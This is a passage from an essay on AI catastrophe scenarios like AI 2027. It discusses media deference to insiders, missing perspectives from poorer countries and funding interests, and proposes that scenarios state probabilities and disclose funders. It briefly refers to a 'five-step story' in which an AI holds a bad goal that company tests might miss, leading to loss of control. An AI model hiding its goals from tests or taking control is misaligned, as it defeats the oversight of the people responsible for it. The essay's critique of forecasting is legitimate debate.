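Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has had this power for years. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning, journalists mostly assumed that the people who build AI know best what it will do. Bender objected to how the news "constructed" expertise by treating insiders of every kind with wonder and putting critics in a box for sceptics. She has a point, because forecasts about society depend on things that training a model does not teach, such as how governments respond to a crisis and how quickly hospitals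 adopt new software.

Scenarios can also leave out people in poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere. It mentions the disinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before modern chatbots existed, so a writer in Nairobi might have started *AI 2027* with an election.

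Money may influence the choice too. Marcus has guessed that people who warn of AI catastrophe have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, according to Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), but he gives no calculation. Lennard suspects that largely the same people will profit from AI and from investment in AI safety.

Self-interest explains less of the talk about extinction than some critics suppose. If such talk were mainly good advertising, the heads of Nvidia and Meta would probably join in, but they have tended to play down the danger. Lennard herself notes that AI companies' shares fell during the September warnings. It is useful to know whether someone has a financial interest in a warning, but the warning can still be true, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns about fires.

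### What would an honest scenario include?

The most obvious addition to a scenario is an estimate of how likely it is, which Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose in *A Better Crystal Ball*. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) reports that several forecasters who commented on the proposal doubted that scenarios and probabilities could be combined when uncertainty is very deep. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. But an author who cannot justify "12%" can usually say whether he means nearer 1% or nearer 50%, and a reader who has just finished a story needs to know which. Stating the probability as a number of cases out of a hundred may help, because people commit the conjunction fallacy less often when they think in such counts.

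Giving a scenario several endings is useful if readers can learn from why the endings differ. The two endings of *AI 2027* show how much depends on one committee's decision. But both follow from the same first half, so neither fits the view of a reader who doubts that AI research will speed up so quickly. The Centre for Future Generations has a scenario that does fit this view, "Plateau".

A scenario or film should disclose who funded it, what laws the funders are campaigning for, who could veto a scene, and whether any company helped with the script or supplied interviewees. An exercise should also disclose which events the organisers fixed in advance. These facts don't make a scenario wrong, but they help people know where to look for omissions.

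Experts who disagree with a scenario help most when they say which step they reject. One critic of the five-step story might think a company's tests would catch the bad goal, while another might expect AI research to be hard to automate. The first would want money spent on better tests, and the second might reasonably want it spent on something else.

A film could show most of this on a card before the credits, without interrupting the story for footnotes. The card for an imaginary film about the five-step story might read: "We think about 5 in 100 futures go roughly like this, and about 15 more end in a loss of control by some other route. A foundation that wants a ban on superintelligence paid for this film. Two of the experts you have seen think the third step will not happen, and their reasons are on our website." Film-makers who fear that such a card would spoil the effect could test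 this by showing the card to half of their preview audiences, then asking everyone how likely they think the story is and what they intend to do about it.
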